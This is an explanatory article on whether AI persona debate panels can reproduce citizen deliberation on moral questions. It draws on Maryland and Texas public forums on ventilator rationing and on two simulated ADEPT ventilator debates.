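# AI persona debate panels compared with citizen deliberation on moral questions

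## Citizen panels, persona panels and what it would mean for one to reproduce the other

A mini-public is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who learn about an issue, discuss it and give a considered judgment. Governments tend to convene one when politicians find a question hard to settle. Ireland did so on abortion, British Columbia on its voting system, and South Korea on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. According to the OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation*, public authorities in 28 countries ran 716 such processes between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 randomly selected participants. *2025 review* (2026) counts 58 that were launched or completed in Germany in 2025.

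A persona panel is a set of language-model instances, each prompted to play a character, that debate and then vote. (A language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which produces text in response to text.) Persona panels are newer and much cheaper than citizen panels. Some researchers give each character an ethical theory to defend, while others give it the age, sex and home region of a member of the public.

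A human panel's conclusions depend partly on who takes part and how the organisers word the question, but nobody can afford to convene a panel twenty times with different members to measure these effects. Persona panels are attractive because a researcher can rerun them in this way. Researchers can learn about people from the results only if persona panels respond to the same changes in the same way as human panels, and that claim has to be made more precise before anyone can test it.

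### How a mini-public runs

*Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė's chapter in a 2020 OECD report, sorts 289 cases into twelve models, three of which are relevant here.

| Model | Average members | Average days of meetings | Time from first to last meeting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 47 weeks | Detailed recommendations, usually by majority vote |
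| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4.1 | 5 weeks | Collective recommendations |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | Consecutive days | Individual opinions before and after |

The assembly averages are rough because they rest on only six cases. The labels are not always reliable either. Česnulaitytė reclassified three British "citizens' assemblies" as juries because of how they ran. The last column shows the difference that matters most for a comparison with machines. Members of an assembly or a jury have to work out recommendations together, but members of a deliberative poll never have to agree on anything. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in 1988, the organisers survey the members, let them learn and talk, and survey them again.

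A poll of this kind is meant to show what the whole public would think if it could deliberate under good conditions, as *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* explains. Its result is already an estimate about millions of people who did not deliberate, so a persona panel used in place of the poll would be an estimate of that estimate.

All three models go through roughly the same stages. Recruitment often starts with what practitioners call a civic lottery. The organisers typically post 10,000 to 20,000 invitations to a random sample of the population, and draw the final group from those who accept so that it resembles the population on traits such as age, sex and region. Somebody has to decide which traits to balance. Lindell (2023), in *Internal dynamics at work*, notes that British Columbia's 2004 assembly balanced its draw for gender, geography and age but not ethnicity. The organisers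 had to appoint indigenous members afterwards.

In the learning stage, which comes next, participants get briefing material that sets out the arguments on each side, and they question experts, campaigners and people with direct experience of the issue. Assembly members can usually ask for more witnesses, which is one reason assemblies take so long. Lindell warns that participants may use expert testimony selectively to confirm what they already believed, and adds that researchers have studied the role of experts surprisingly little.

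Participants then talk in small groups. A trained facilitator normally keeps the discussion civil and draws out people who would otherwise stay silent. The German "planning cell" has no facilitators, which saves money but risks letting confident members dominate. At the end, members of an assembly vote, often with a minority report for those who lost, while participants in a deliberative poll answer its questionnaire again.

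*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* gives a good example of the polling version. In 2021 a national sample of 962 Americans discussed climate and energy policy online in 104 groups of about ten. Software moderated the discussions, limiting each turn to 45 seconds and nudging people who had not spoken. Opinion shifted significantly on 66 of the 72 questions. A separate sample of 661 people answered essentially the same questionnaire before and after the discussions without deliberating, so the researchers could account for changes that the news of those weeks would have caused anyway. Conclusions about simulated panels depend on controls like this one, which are discussed again below.

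### How a persona panel runs

In a typical persona panel, a single language model plays every member. A controlling program sends the model a separate request for each turn. The model retains nothing between requests, so a character's "memory" of the debate is text that the program adds to each new request.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a persona panel in which six characters debate for three rounds, each speaking once per round in random order. Each request to the model opens with a persona prompt, which tells the model that it is a South Korean citizen of a certain age, sex, region, education, occupation and household, and adds a short life story. The request then gives the issue, two opposing positions and the discussion so far. The model replies in two to four sentences, which the program adds to a shared transcript for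 the next character's request. Before the debate and after every round, the program also asks each character privately which position it is closer to. It keeps these answers out of the transcript and uses each character's last answer as its ballot.

Panels of ethical theorists work in much the same way. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) introduces ADEPT, a system built for medical dilemmas that runs opening statements, rebuttals and a secret ballot. Each character has a file that lists such things as its core principle and the lines of argument it should avoid.

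Both designs lack much of what a mini-public has. The researcher selects the panel by choosing prompts rather than by lottery, though Jang and colleagues at least draw theirs from a large pool of census-based profiles. Neither design has expert witnesses to question or a facilitator to bring in quiet participants, although a facilitator is less necessary when the program gives everyone one turn per round.

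### A panel of theories and a sample of people

Persona panels use two kinds of character. A framework persona, such as a deontologist or a disability-rights advocate, is defined by an ethical theory or a stakeholder role. A citizen persona has the traits of a member of the public, such as age, sex, region and party. Four theories recur in the framework panels. Each can be applied to the question of whether a doctor may take a ventilator from a patient who is getting worse and give it to another with better chances.

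- Consequentialism is the view that moral properties such as rightness "depend only on consequences", in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*. A consequentialist would move the ventilator if that led to the best outcome overall, which utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, measure in welfare.
- Deontology, which takes its name from the Greek for duty, is a family of theories about which choices morality requires, forbids or permits, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) sets it in opposition to consequentialism. A deontologist (a Kantian, for instance, who accepts only principles that everyone could act on) may hold that taking the machine wrongs the first patient even if more people survive.
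- Virtue ethics concerns the kind of person one should strive to be, and grounds morality in the character traits that enable people to flourish, as *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) summarises it. A virtue ethicist would consider what a just and compassionate doctor would do at that bedside.
- Care ethics grounds morality in relationships and in responsibilities to people who are dependent and vulnerable, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* traces it mainly to work by Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings in the mid-1980s. A care ethicist would reason from the particulars, including what the doctor already owes to the patient on the machine.

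Hardly anyone outside philosophy holds one of these theories. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, points out that utilitarianism and Kantian ethics have never won over more than a tiny minority, and describes ordinary morality as a loose collection of fairly specific rules that can outweigh one another. For example, most people think lying is generally wrong, but very few think it wrong to lie to prevent a murder. Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018), in *Deciphering moral intuition*, propose that people judge the character of the person, the act and its consequences all at once. If so, a single juror combines roughly what a framework panel divides among three members. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* allows that lay people have moral tendencies that partly mirror the theories, though there is little reason to think they reason from them.

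Even philosophers don't divide neatly among moral theories. In the 2020 survey reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 32% of respondents accepted or leaned towards deontology, 31% consequentialism and 37% virtue ethics, including people who endorsed more than one. Only 20%, 21% and 25% chose one theory exclusively, and the remaining third or so combined theories or gave some other answer. Philosophers' verdicts on cases are also a poor guide to the theory they hold. In the same survey, 63% would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, about twice the share that accepted or leaned towards consequentialism.

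A panel of personas that each represent a moral theory is not a sample of people, even if the theories appear in the right proportions. A citizen who is drawn to several considerations can change her mind by weighing them differently, whereas instructions to argue as a Kantian discourage a persona from doing so. If that persona votes for the option that saves the most lives, it is hard to know whether to count the vote as persuasion or as a failure to follow the prompt.

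There is still a respectable case for framework panels. Lindell cites the political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer, who care most that "all the vantage points for criticizing policy get represented", however many people hold them. A panel with one seat per theory suits that aim quite well. Its vote count is harder to defend, because it partly reflects how many seats the researcher gave to each outlook.

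Some designs combine the two kinds of persona. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), a classroom system for ethics discussions, a bare instruction to adopt a deontological perspective often produced vague answers, so the designers made the deontologist a philosophy student with a background in political science and the care ethicist a social-welfare student who had volunteered in the community. This made the characters more distinct, but it also means that swapping a character in an experiment changes both a theory and a biography.

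### Four tests

A persona panel would reproduce a human one if it met these conditions:

1. Its members' starting opinions match those of the people they represent.
2. Changing its membership changes reasons and outcomes as it does among people.
3. Changing the framing of the question does the same.
4. Its members change their opinions because they hear one another, to the extent that people do.

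Starting opinions are the easiest thing to check for citizen personas, though framework personas can't be checked this way because they have no population to match. Jang and colleagues put eight policy questions from two Korean national surveys to 640 personas. With GPT-6-sol, the OpenAI model they relied on most, the share of personas choosing a given position differed from the human share by 31 percentage points on average. The gap was 41 points with no persona and 30 with only four demographic facts, so adding a life story to those facts made no further difference. The personas were also too alike. On three environmental questions with long lists of options, two Koreans of the same sex, age band, education and region picked the same pair of answers 4 to 8% of the time, compared with 46 to 47% for two matching personas. This similarity seems more damaging for a debate than the error in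 the averages, since a panel could have the right average and still contain too little disagreement to argue about.

Reproducing the effects of a panel's membership is harder. Lindell describes Finnish groups that discussed immigration, where the presence of an immigrant affected what the others came to think. The researchers named the scarcity of immigrants as one important reason why opinions polarised in an anti-immigrant direction. A composition effect is any change in reasons or outcome that comes from changing who is on the panel. In a persona panel, part of this effect is automatic. Adding a lawyer produces legal arguments because the prompt calls for them. It is more informative to look at how the remaining members respond, and whether they move in the direction that people would. Zohny treats sensitivity to the panel's composition as one mark of success for ADEPT. This makes sense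 for a tool that maps arguments, but it isn't enough to show likeness to people, because a panel that changed sharply with every substitution would be as unlike a human group as one that never changed.

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same question in different terms, for example as patients saved or as patients left to die. Language models' answers also shift with the order of the options, the letters that label them and the response scale, so Jang and colleagues shuffled the order and removed the labels and scales. People have similar quirks, though not necessarily the same ones. A researcher who rewords a moral question for a persona panel needs to rule out layout as the cause of any change in its answers.

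The condition about hearing others is easy to overstate, because people also change their minds without discussion. Gastil (2018), in *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation*, describes a randomised trial in which Carman and colleagues assigned 961 Americans to 76 discussion groups on medical evidence and gave another 377 the reading material alone. The readers' share of correct answers on a knowledge test rose by 8%, compared with 17% for a three-day citizens' panel, the discussion format with the largest gain. Reading alone therefore produced a gain nearly half as large, and some of the difference presumably came from the seven experts who addressed the panel. Attitudes changed less consistently than knowledge. The fair standard for personas is the share of human change that comes from discussion, which is well below the total.

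### Two measures

Two subtractions make the tests about membership and hearing others concrete. Both are needed because language models' answers vary from run to run, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. When Jang and colleagues gave the same survey to the same personas again, GPT-6-sol changed 16% of its answers, and the range across six models was 5 to 30%.

For the composition effect, take the typical difference in outcome between a run of panel A and a run of panel B, and subtract the typical difference between two runs of panel A:

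$$C = D_{\text{between panels}} - D_{\text{reruns}}$$

Suppose panel A gives an option four votes out of six, and panel B, with two members replaced, gives it two. The gap is two votes. If reruns of panel A usually differ from each other by one vote, the composition effect is one vote. If they usually differ by two, there is no evidence of an effect. A researcher who runs each panel only once cannot calculate $C$, even if the two transcripts differ sharply. The problem is worse for human panels, since participants can't forget a discussion and start again. The nearest substitute is to compare similarly composed small groups within one large event.

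The interaction effect is the part of opinion change that occurs only because participants hear one another. To isolate it, Jang and colleagues run a sealed monologue: each agent (one instance of the model playing one character) speaks for the same number of rounds but sees only its own turns. If $M$ is the share of agents whose private answer changes, then

$$I = M_{\text{debate}} - M_{\text{monologue}}$$

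If 40% of agents switched sides in debate and 35% did so in monologue, the interaction effect would be 5 percentage points, but a researcher who looked only at the debate would attribute all 40 to discussion. This error is a real risk, because much of the movement in Jang and colleagues' experiments also occurred in the monologues.

The monologue is one of several controls, and it helps to line them up with what researchers do to people.

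| Between the two surveys | People | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A control group that only answers the questionnaire | The same survey again |
| Reading | A control group that gets only the booklet | A survey after written summaries |
| Speaking, without hearing anyone | No standard equivalent | Sealed monologue |
| Discussion | The mini-public | The debate |

The gap in the third row means that $I$ has no exact human counterpart. A reading-only group comes closest, but its members don't have to put a view into words several times, and doing so might well change some minds.

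$I$ can also mislead when read alone. If three agents move from position A to position B in debate, and three move from B to A in the monologue, $I$ is zero because the amount of movement is equal, although the other speakers plainly made a difference. It is safer to compare the final positions as well, as Jang and colleagues do. $I$ can also be negative, which would mean that the other speakers made the agents less likely to change position.

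### Behaving like people and deliberating well

Everything so far concerns the descriptive question of whether the panel behaves like a human panel. Jang and colleagues separate this from the normative question of whether the exchange is good deliberation, by which they mean balanced, inclusive and responsive to reasons. A panel can meet either standard without meeting the other.

Researchers often score transcripts with the Discourse Quality Index, which codes each contribution for how well the speaker justifies it, how much respect it shows and whether it appeals to the common good. Jang and colleagues used AI judges to apply such scores to simulated debates. Debates in which no agent changed sides scored at least as well as those in which nearly half did, on every measure except appeals to the common good. High scores are therefore weak evidence that participants were listening to each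 other. But a lack of opinion change doesn't make deliberation bad. Lindell insists that opinion change can never in itself be a criterion of quality, because people may deliberate well and keep their original views, with a clearer idea of why they hold them.

The problem remains if we judge a panel's conclusion instead of its conversation. Gastil observes that there is no morally neutral standpoint for judging the quality of a democratic system's decisions, so defenders of mini-publics have to base their case on the process.

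A simulation that passed all four tests would reproduce the faults of human panels, including the drift in the Finnish groups with few immigrants. Lindell also cites studies in which groups gave men's arguments more weight, and concerns that members from disadvantaged groups speak less and that others take them less seriously. Someone trying to forecast what an assembly will decide needs a model with these faults, but a hospital ethics committee looking for arguments it has overlooked would rather leave them out.

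## Citizens deliberate on who gets a ventilator: forums in Maryland and Texas

Researchers have asked citizens, and panels of AI personas in two simulated debates, who should get a ventilator (a machine that breathes for a patient) when there are too few. The most detailed evidence on what citizens concluded and how they reasoned comes from Maryland, where a team led from Johns Hopkins University held 15 half-day forums between May 2012 and May 2014. *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2018) reports the results for 324 participants. The team wanted to hear from the public before anyone drafted rules for the state, whereas most earlier consultations had invited comments on rules that experts had already written.

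### How the forums ran

The forums resembled a deliberative poll more than a citizens' assembly, because participants answered a survey before and after the discussion and never had to agree. The team couldn't afford random selection, so it recruited through newspaper and radio advertisements, Craigslist, colleges and religious institutions, and gave lay participants a meal and a gift card worth $50 to $100. Because participants chose to spend most of a Saturday discussing ventilators, they may well have differed from other residents.

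Participants sat at tables of five to nine, which the organisers mixed by sex and race. They filled in the first survey, heard a half-hour briefing about a severe influenza pandemic, and then discussed what to do when more patients need ventilators than there are ventilators to use. Trained volunteers took each table through six possible principles:

- Give priority to the patients most likely to survive the current illness.
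- Give priority to those likely to live longest after recovering, taking other illnesses into account.
- Give priority to those who have lived through the fewest stages of life.
- Give priority to those with particular value to others in a pandemic, such as clinicians and vaccine workers.
- Treat patients in the order they arrive.
- Hold a lottery.

Participants then discussed at their tables whether doctors may ever take a ventilator from a patient whose life depends on it and give it to someone in equal need. Over lunch they questioned a panel of experts, whom the organisers had told to give facts, not their opinions of the principles. Afterwards they had a last discussion and completed the second survey.

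Eight of the forums were for lay people and seven were for professionals, meaning anyone who worked in health care, public health or disaster response. The team separated the two groups because two pilot meetings had made it worry that people at a mixed table would defer to whoever seemed to be an expert. This is a sensible precaution if the aim is to learn what lay people think, but it means the forums can't show how a discussion among lay people changes when a doctor joins. That kind of composition effect would be the most useful for judging a persona panel.

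### Which patients should come first

In the second survey, participants rated how often each principle should guide decisions, on a five-point scale from never to always. After the pilots, the team also asked which principle to use first, and 221 people answered. Each cell shows the percentage of lay participants, followed by the percentage of professionals.

| Principle | Never or rarely | Often or always | Use first |
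|---|---|---|---|
| Survive current illness | 7.8 / 6.8 | 69.1 / 77.0 | 35.3 / 22.5 |
| Live longest | 21.0 / 2.7 | 50.2 / 74.3 | 29.3 / 54.9 |
| Fewest life stages | 31.5 / 19.2 | 31.1 / 24.7 | 3.3 / 2.8 |
| Value to others | 20.6 / 23.6 | 48.4 / 47.2 | 19.3 / 12.7 |
| First come, first served | 43.7 / 59.5 | 23.7 / 13.5 | 12.0 / 4.2 |
| Lottery | 85.5 / 71.2 | 2.4 / 9.6 | 0.7 / 2.8 |

Lay participants slightly preferred to start by saving the most lives, while more than half of the professionals would start by saving the most years of life. A consequentialist could defend either rule, so the two groups seem to disagree more about which outcome to count than about whether outcomes matter.

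Medical training may not explain this gap, because the professionals differed from the lay participants in many other ways. Among the professionals, 80% were white and 94% had a college degree, compared with 58% and 63% of lay participants. The professionals were also about twice as likely to have made a decision about continuing or stopping someone's treatment. Biddison and colleagues adjusted for race, age, sex, region and parenthood, but not for income or education. After adjustment, the professionals' odds of supporting the use of life-years often or always were 2.07 times those of lay participants. The 95% confidence interval for this odds ratio ran from 0.89 to 4.81. It includes 1, which would mean equal odds in both groups, so the data are compatible with no difference.

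Some of the other figures are less clear-cut than they look. A lottery was very unpopular, but the word "rarely" allows for exceptions. In *Community Perspectives on Allocating Scarce Medical Resources*, Weaver draws on more than three dozen such meetings run by RESOLVE, the mediation organisation that managed the Maryland forums. She recalls that some participants disliked lotteries in general but thought one might be the fairest way to choose between patients who were otherwise equal.

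Nearly half of each group would use "value to others" often or always, but people meant different things by it. Some meant workers who could help during the pandemic, and others meant people with the skills to rebuild society afterwards. A persona panel could match the 48% figure without reproducing this disagreement.

People did not simply vote for their own interests. Participants under 60 were more likely than older ones to object to giving priority to those who had lived through the fewest life stages, even though this rule would generally have favoured the younger participants.

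### Taking a ventilator away

The groups were also divided on removing a ventilator. After the discussion, 58% of lay participants said providers should sometimes do this, 25.8% said they never should and 16.1% were unsure. Among professionals, 78.6% said yes, 11.4% said no and 10% were unsure.

Withholding a treatment means never starting it, while withdrawing it means stopping it. Most experts regard the two as morally equivalent. *Ethical Considerations in the Care of the Critically Ill and Injured* (2014), a consensus statement published by the American College of Chest Physicians, recommends that disaster policies reflect this view. Doctors outside the United States often share it. In *Swedish Intensive Care Physicians' Attitudes Towards Withholding or Withdrawing Life‐Sustaining Treatment*, a survey about critically ill children, 89% of respondents agreed there is no ethical difference.

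Many of the Maryland participants did not accept this. One lay person asked whether removing a ventilator violated the Hippocratic oath, and lay participants were especially uneasy about taking one from a patient who was not getting worse. Professionals worried more about the distress and legal consequences of removal. Weaver heard some people argue that a patient who has been given a life-saving resource has a right to keep it until recovery or death. Many thought removal was acceptable if the patient consented, but that does not settle what to do when a patient refuses.

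Biddison and colleagues suggest that lay participants distinguished between acts and omissions. They also point out that if ventilators are never reallocated, any set of priorities eventually turns into first come, first served, because once every ventilator is in use, a later patient can't have one however good her chances are. Yet 44% of lay participants would never or rarely use that principle, and 42% opposed reallocation or were unsure about it. Some people may have held both views, though the published totals don't show how many.

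The public's view of withdrawing versus withholding treatment also depends on the case. In *Nuanced Public Support for Rationing Treatments by Withdrawing and Withholding*, which concerns decisions about which treatments a health system will pay for, people judged withholding more problematic in four of eleven circumstances and withdrawing in only two. One possible explanation is that starting a treatment at least shows whether it works. Giving a citizen persona a general rule that withdrawing is worse would therefore be a mistake.

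Discussion appears to have had a large effect on this question. Of the roughly 245 people who answered it both before and after, 122 (49.8%) changed their minds. Biddison and colleagues don't report the direction of these changes. *Getting Real* (Elson, Gwon and colleagues, 2021), a review of Maryland's response to COVID-19, says that people came to recognise that reallocation would probably save more lives. This is plausible for many of them, but probably not for all. Only 63% of all respondents said yes at the end, so if every change had been towards yes, only about 13% would have said yes at the start. It seems more likely that some people moved towards no or became unsure.

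There was no control group either. Some people may have changed their answer because of the briefing or the expert panel, and others may have answered a difficult question differently the second time. The 49.8% is therefore an upper limit on the effect of participants talking to one another.

### Race and place

African American participants were less willing than white participants to favour patients with more years ahead of them. Their odds of wanting to use life-years often or always were about a third as high (odds ratio 0.34, confidence interval 0.21 to 0.58). If 60% of white participants favoured using life-years this often, about 34% of comparable African American participants would. African American participants' odds of wanting to use first come, first served were more than twice as high (odds ratio 2.36, confidence interval 1.29 to 4.29). If 20% of white participants favoured that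 principle, 37% of comparable African American participants would.

The groups might differ because a rule based on expected years of life would count serious illnesses against patients. *Maryland Framework for the Allocation of Scarce Life-sustaining Medical Resources* (Daugherty-Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2017), the rules that the team drafted after the forums, notes that poor people and people of colour are more likely to have several such illnesses, partly because they have had worse access to care. *COVID-19 ventilator rationing protocols* (2021), a review of six studies with 10,591 participants, found signs that disadvantaged groups worry about this, although only 1,247 of the participants belonged to those groups. The Maryland forums also had few Black participants (70 in all), and Biddison and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for robust comparisons by ethnicity.

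Where people lived seemed to matter too. *The Community Speaks* (Daugherty Biddison, 2014) compared the project's two pilot meetings, which together drew 68 people from an affluent suburb and an inner-city neighbourhood. According to Krisberg (2014), the Baltimore group spent a lot of time on whether convicted felons should be eligible for ventilators, and insisted that ability to pay should not matter. The suburban group, in Howard County, worried that patients might die while officials were still deciding, and wanted them to rely on science or statistics. But a partnership that prepares the county for disasters had recruited the Howard County group, according to *Who should be saved?* (Medical Xpress, 2014), and this may explain the group's interest in logistics as much as where its members lived.

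The materials may also have influenced participants' views. Even after adjustment for race and region, the odds of wanting to use life-years often or always were only about a quarter as high among pilot participants as among later ones. The team had revised its background document, briefing and surveys after the pilots. The new wording might explain part of the difference, as might differences in who attended.

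These comparisons show that different people brought different views to the forums. They don't show whether swapping some members for others would have changed what the rest concluded, because nobody assigned participants to groups at random. The organisers gave tables within the same forum a similar mix of people, so the variation between those tables would indicate how much results differ by chance, but Biddison and colleagues do not report results for individual tables.

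### Reasoning that fits no single theory

Many lay participants first tried to avoid the choice by asking whether patients could share a ventilator or take turns, and whether somebody could build more. This is a reasonable response to a shortage, though in a philosophy seminar it would count as avoiding the question. When COVID-19 reached Maryland in 2020, the governor concentrated on adding beds, staff and ventilators, and the state got through that spring without rationing them. A framework persona instructed to choose between two patients has little reason to look for such alternatives.

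Other participants wanted to give up their own place. One would do so for "someone else's grandchild, expecting maybe someone would do the same for mine". This reasoning includes some of the concern for dependants that a care ethicist would stress and an expectation of fair return, and it also favours the young. Expert guidance rules out the practice because hospitals can't run an allocation system in which patients choose who gets their ventilators.

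Participants mostly discussed fairness through local examples. One saw no point in discussing first come, first served, because people without insurance wouldn't get a ventilator anyway. This objection concerns how hospitals would apply the principle, not whether it is a good one. Participants also feared that the rich would buy their way in or that patients would falsify their medical histories. Some thought prisoners should have low priority, or didn't want people from West Virginia and Pennsylvania using Maryland's ventilators. None of the six principles covers these views about who deserves care or belongs to the community, and none of the four ethical theories that recur in framework panels would readily produce them.

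Both lay participants and professionals doubted that any one principle would work alone. They were open to combining several and changing the mix as the pandemic worsened, but they also asked for firm rules that everyone knew in advance. Because these two wishes are in tension, the forums are a good source of the partly settled positions that real people hold.

The record of this reasoning has gaps because the team couldn't pay for transcription. Volunteers typed notes at each table instead, and the participants' remarks in Biddison and colleagues' paper come from those notes. The notes are good enough to show which considerations came up, but they are a poor basis for working out who persuaded whom or for scoring the discussion turn by turn, as researchers do with persona debates.

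### The same protocol in Central Texas

In March 2018 much of the same team repeated the exercise in Texas. *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation* (Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues, 2020) describes six forums with 30 people in total, nearly half of them of Hispanic, Latino or Spanish descent. Five forums met in San Antonio, including one of professionals, and the sixth met in rural Colorado County. Each Texas forum was a single discussion group of four to seven people, whereas the Maryland forums averaged more than twenty.

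| Answer after discussion | Central Texas | Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| Use often or always: survive current illness | 86.7% | 71.0% |
| Live longest | 50.0% | 56.1% |
| Fewest life stages | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| Value to others | 40.0% | 48.1% |
| First come, first served | 26.7% | 21.0% |
| Lottery | 10.0% | 3.9% |
| Reallocate a ventilator in some situations: yes | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| No | 13.8% | 21.9% |
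| Unsure | 24.1% | 15.2% |

The near-identical support for reallocation is weak evidence that people in Maryland and Texas agree. Only 29 Texans answered that question, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

The two states differed more in their discussions than in their votes. Texans kept returning to family, which is not part of any of the six principles. A Colorado County participant said that injured parents would nearly always tell doctors to treat their children first. In San Antonio, someone asked whether it should count that a patient was a mother, and another participant said local people "see themselves as a whole family". Schoch-Spana and colleagues link this to *familismo*, a strong sense of attachment and obligation to relatives that researchers associate particularly with people of Mexican origin. They suggest that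 Texas officials may have to give family more weight than officials elsewhere do.

This finding is interesting but tentative. Much of the San Antonio evidence comes from the professionals' group, whose members were partly describing the community they served. Marylanders also offered their ventilators to grandchildren, so the difference is one of emphasis. The methods also differed slightly. In Texas, the sessions lasted about seven hours, the reallocation discussion came after the expert panel instead of before it, note-takers checked their notes against audio recordings, and a different researcher coded the themes. Still, someone who compared only the survey answers would have concluded that participants in the two states thought much alike, so a test of persona panels needs to compare reasons as well as votes.

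Texans also explained why withdrawing a ventilator felt different from withholding one. Some objected on religious grounds, saying that only a higher power should decide when a person dies. Others thought it unfair to take a ventilator from someone who had already met the conditions for getting it. One participant said, "If I know the criteria going in and out, I think that is fair." Advance notice would therefore largely address the complaint about fairness, but not the religious objection.

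The groups may also have drawn the line in different places. Baker, Box and colleagues report in *Community Values Regarding the Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources* that Texans generally opposed removing ventilators but thought it might be acceptable if the patient was not improving. Lay Marylanders had been especially concerned about patients who were holding steady. The survey question was only whether *any* situations justify removal, so the answers couldn't show such a difference.

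### From the forums to a set of rules

The 2017 Maryland framework adopted only some of the participants' views. It ranks patients mainly by their chance of surviving the current illness. Expected length of life counts only against patients who would probably die within a year anyway, a restriction meant to avoid penalising people for illnesses linked to disadvantage. Age is the first tie-breaker and random selection the second. Elson and colleagues note that the framework left out value to others, which participants had ranked among their top three principles, because the bioethics literature generally opposes giving front-line workers priority.

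The framework's reallocation rules guarantee each patient a minimum trial on the ventilator but lower the priority of anyone whose condition score is unchanged after 120 hours, including the stable patients whom lay Marylanders most wanted to protect. A persona panel that arrived at the framework's rules would therefore agree with bioethicists on some points where the public had disagreed with them, so the participants' own answers are a better benchmark than the framework.

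Maryland's government never adopted the framework, but in March 2020, with COVID-19 cases about to surge, a group of hospital systems began adapting it for their own use.

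## Two simulated ventilator debates with different ethical frameworks

Persona panels have debated much the same dilemma as the Maryland forums. In May 2025 Zohny, a bioethicist at the University of Oxford, published two debates run on his ADEPT system. In each, six personas had to choose a policy for a British health service with 32 ventilators and 58 COVID-19 patients who needed one. He kept four personas for the second debate and replaced the other two. Both panels chose the same policy by four votes to two, but three of the four returning personas changed their votes.

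Zohny concludes that the moral outlooks on a panel can change how it reasons and who sides with whom. This is plausible, but he ran each panel only once, so some or all of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs of the language model. The agreement between the panels is also hard to interpret, because the winning policy left out the question that divided them most.

### Personas, policies and procedure

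Anyone can edit the text files that define ADEPT's personas. In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Press Replay on Ethics*, a blog post about the project, Zohny explains that the files include preferred questions and a reading list. The system doesn't look up the works on the list, so the list can only steer the model towards what it learned about them in training.

A consequentialist, a front-line intensive-care nurse, a disability-rights advocate and a virtue ethicist sat on both panels. A Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist joined them for the first debate, and a Kantian deontologist and a legal adviser took those two seats for the second. Each debate ended with a secret ballot on four policies:

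1. **Dynamic prognosis.** The patients most likely to survive get the ventilators. Doctors reassess everyone every 48 hours, and if a patient's outlook has become much worse they give the ventilator to someone else.
2. **Clinical and equity lottery.** Doctors again rank patients by prognosis. If two patients tie, a lottery decides, with slightly better odds for people from deprived areas and for NHS staff.
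3. **One-shot allocation.** Doctors allocate the ventilators once, by prognosis, and withdraw one only if treatment becomes futile.
4. **Instrumental-value boost.** This is the same as dynamic prognosis, with extra points for essential workers.

All four policies rank patients by prognosis. Maryland's participants could also support first come, first served or a pure lottery, but a persona that objected to ranking patients by their chances had no policy to vote for. The panels therefore agreed on prognosis because every policy included it. The policies differ mainly on whether doctors may withdraw a ventilator, how to break ties and whether to favour certain workers. Each policy combines answers to several of these questions, so a vote doesn't show which answer mattered to the persona. The personas also couldn't propose amendments, though Zohny would like to add bargaining and redrafting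 in future.

### The votes

| Persona | First debate | Second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Option 1 | Option 2 |
| Intensive-care nurse | Option 1 | Option 2 |
| Disability-rights advocate | Option 2 | Option 2 |
| Virtue ethicist | Option 2 | Option 3 |
| Catholic bioethicist | Option 2 | Not on the panel |
| Care ethicist | Option 2 | Not on the panel |
| Legal adviser | Not on the panel | Option 2 |
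| Kantian deontologist | Not on the panel | Option 3 |

In the first debate, the disability-rights advocate and the care ethicist objected to taking a ventilator away from a patient already using it. They also worried about hidden bias in prognosis scores and approved of giving extra weight to deprivation. The Catholic bioethicist thought withdrawal came too close to intentional killing. The nurse and the consequentialist replied that reallocation would save more lives and that safeguards could make it humane.

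In the second debate, the legal adviser argued that Options 1 and 4 might break British law and Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. The nurse and the consequentialist voted for Option 2 this time. The Kantian and the virtue ethicist held out for Option 3, arguing that duty and good character forbid taking a ventilator from one patient for another's benefit.

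According to the abstract of Zohny's paper, the new membership changed the final positions of four continuing personas, but only three of them changed their votes. The fourth, the disability-rights advocate, chose Option 2 both times, though her arguments may have changed.

Calling these changes of mind is also misleading, although the post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre describes the nurse as "flipping" her vote. The two nurses were separate runs of the same prompt with different colleagues, and nothing carried over between debates, so the second nurse had no earlier vote to change. Zohny also didn't take a vote before either debate, so the results can't show whether any persona changed its position during the discussion.

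### How the consequentialist reached a different answer

In the second debate, the consequentialist favored Option 2 after counting harms it had left out of the first: lawsuits, the moral injury that staff might suffer from withdrawing ventilators, and a loss of public trust. This is the most interesting case because a persona concerned only with outcomes might be expected to give the same answer whoever else is present.

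This is consistent with consequentialism, because people avoiding hospitals for fear that doctors will take away their ventilators would be a bad consequence. The scenario was the same in both debates, so these harms would have existed in the first one too, but the first consequentialist missed them. The legal adviser seems to have improved the calculation by supplying information, as an expert witness might for a citizens' jury, which is different from one moral outlook influencing another.

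The consequentialist's estimate of the benefit also changed. In the first debate it argued that dynamic prognosis would produce 6–9 additional survivors, while in the second it estimated that giving up reallocation would reduce the number of survivors by less than 2%. The two figures may not share a baseline, but if both refer to the 58 patients, 2% is about one person. A moderate loss of trust could plausibly outweigh one life, but the loss would have to be much more serious to outweigh six to nine.

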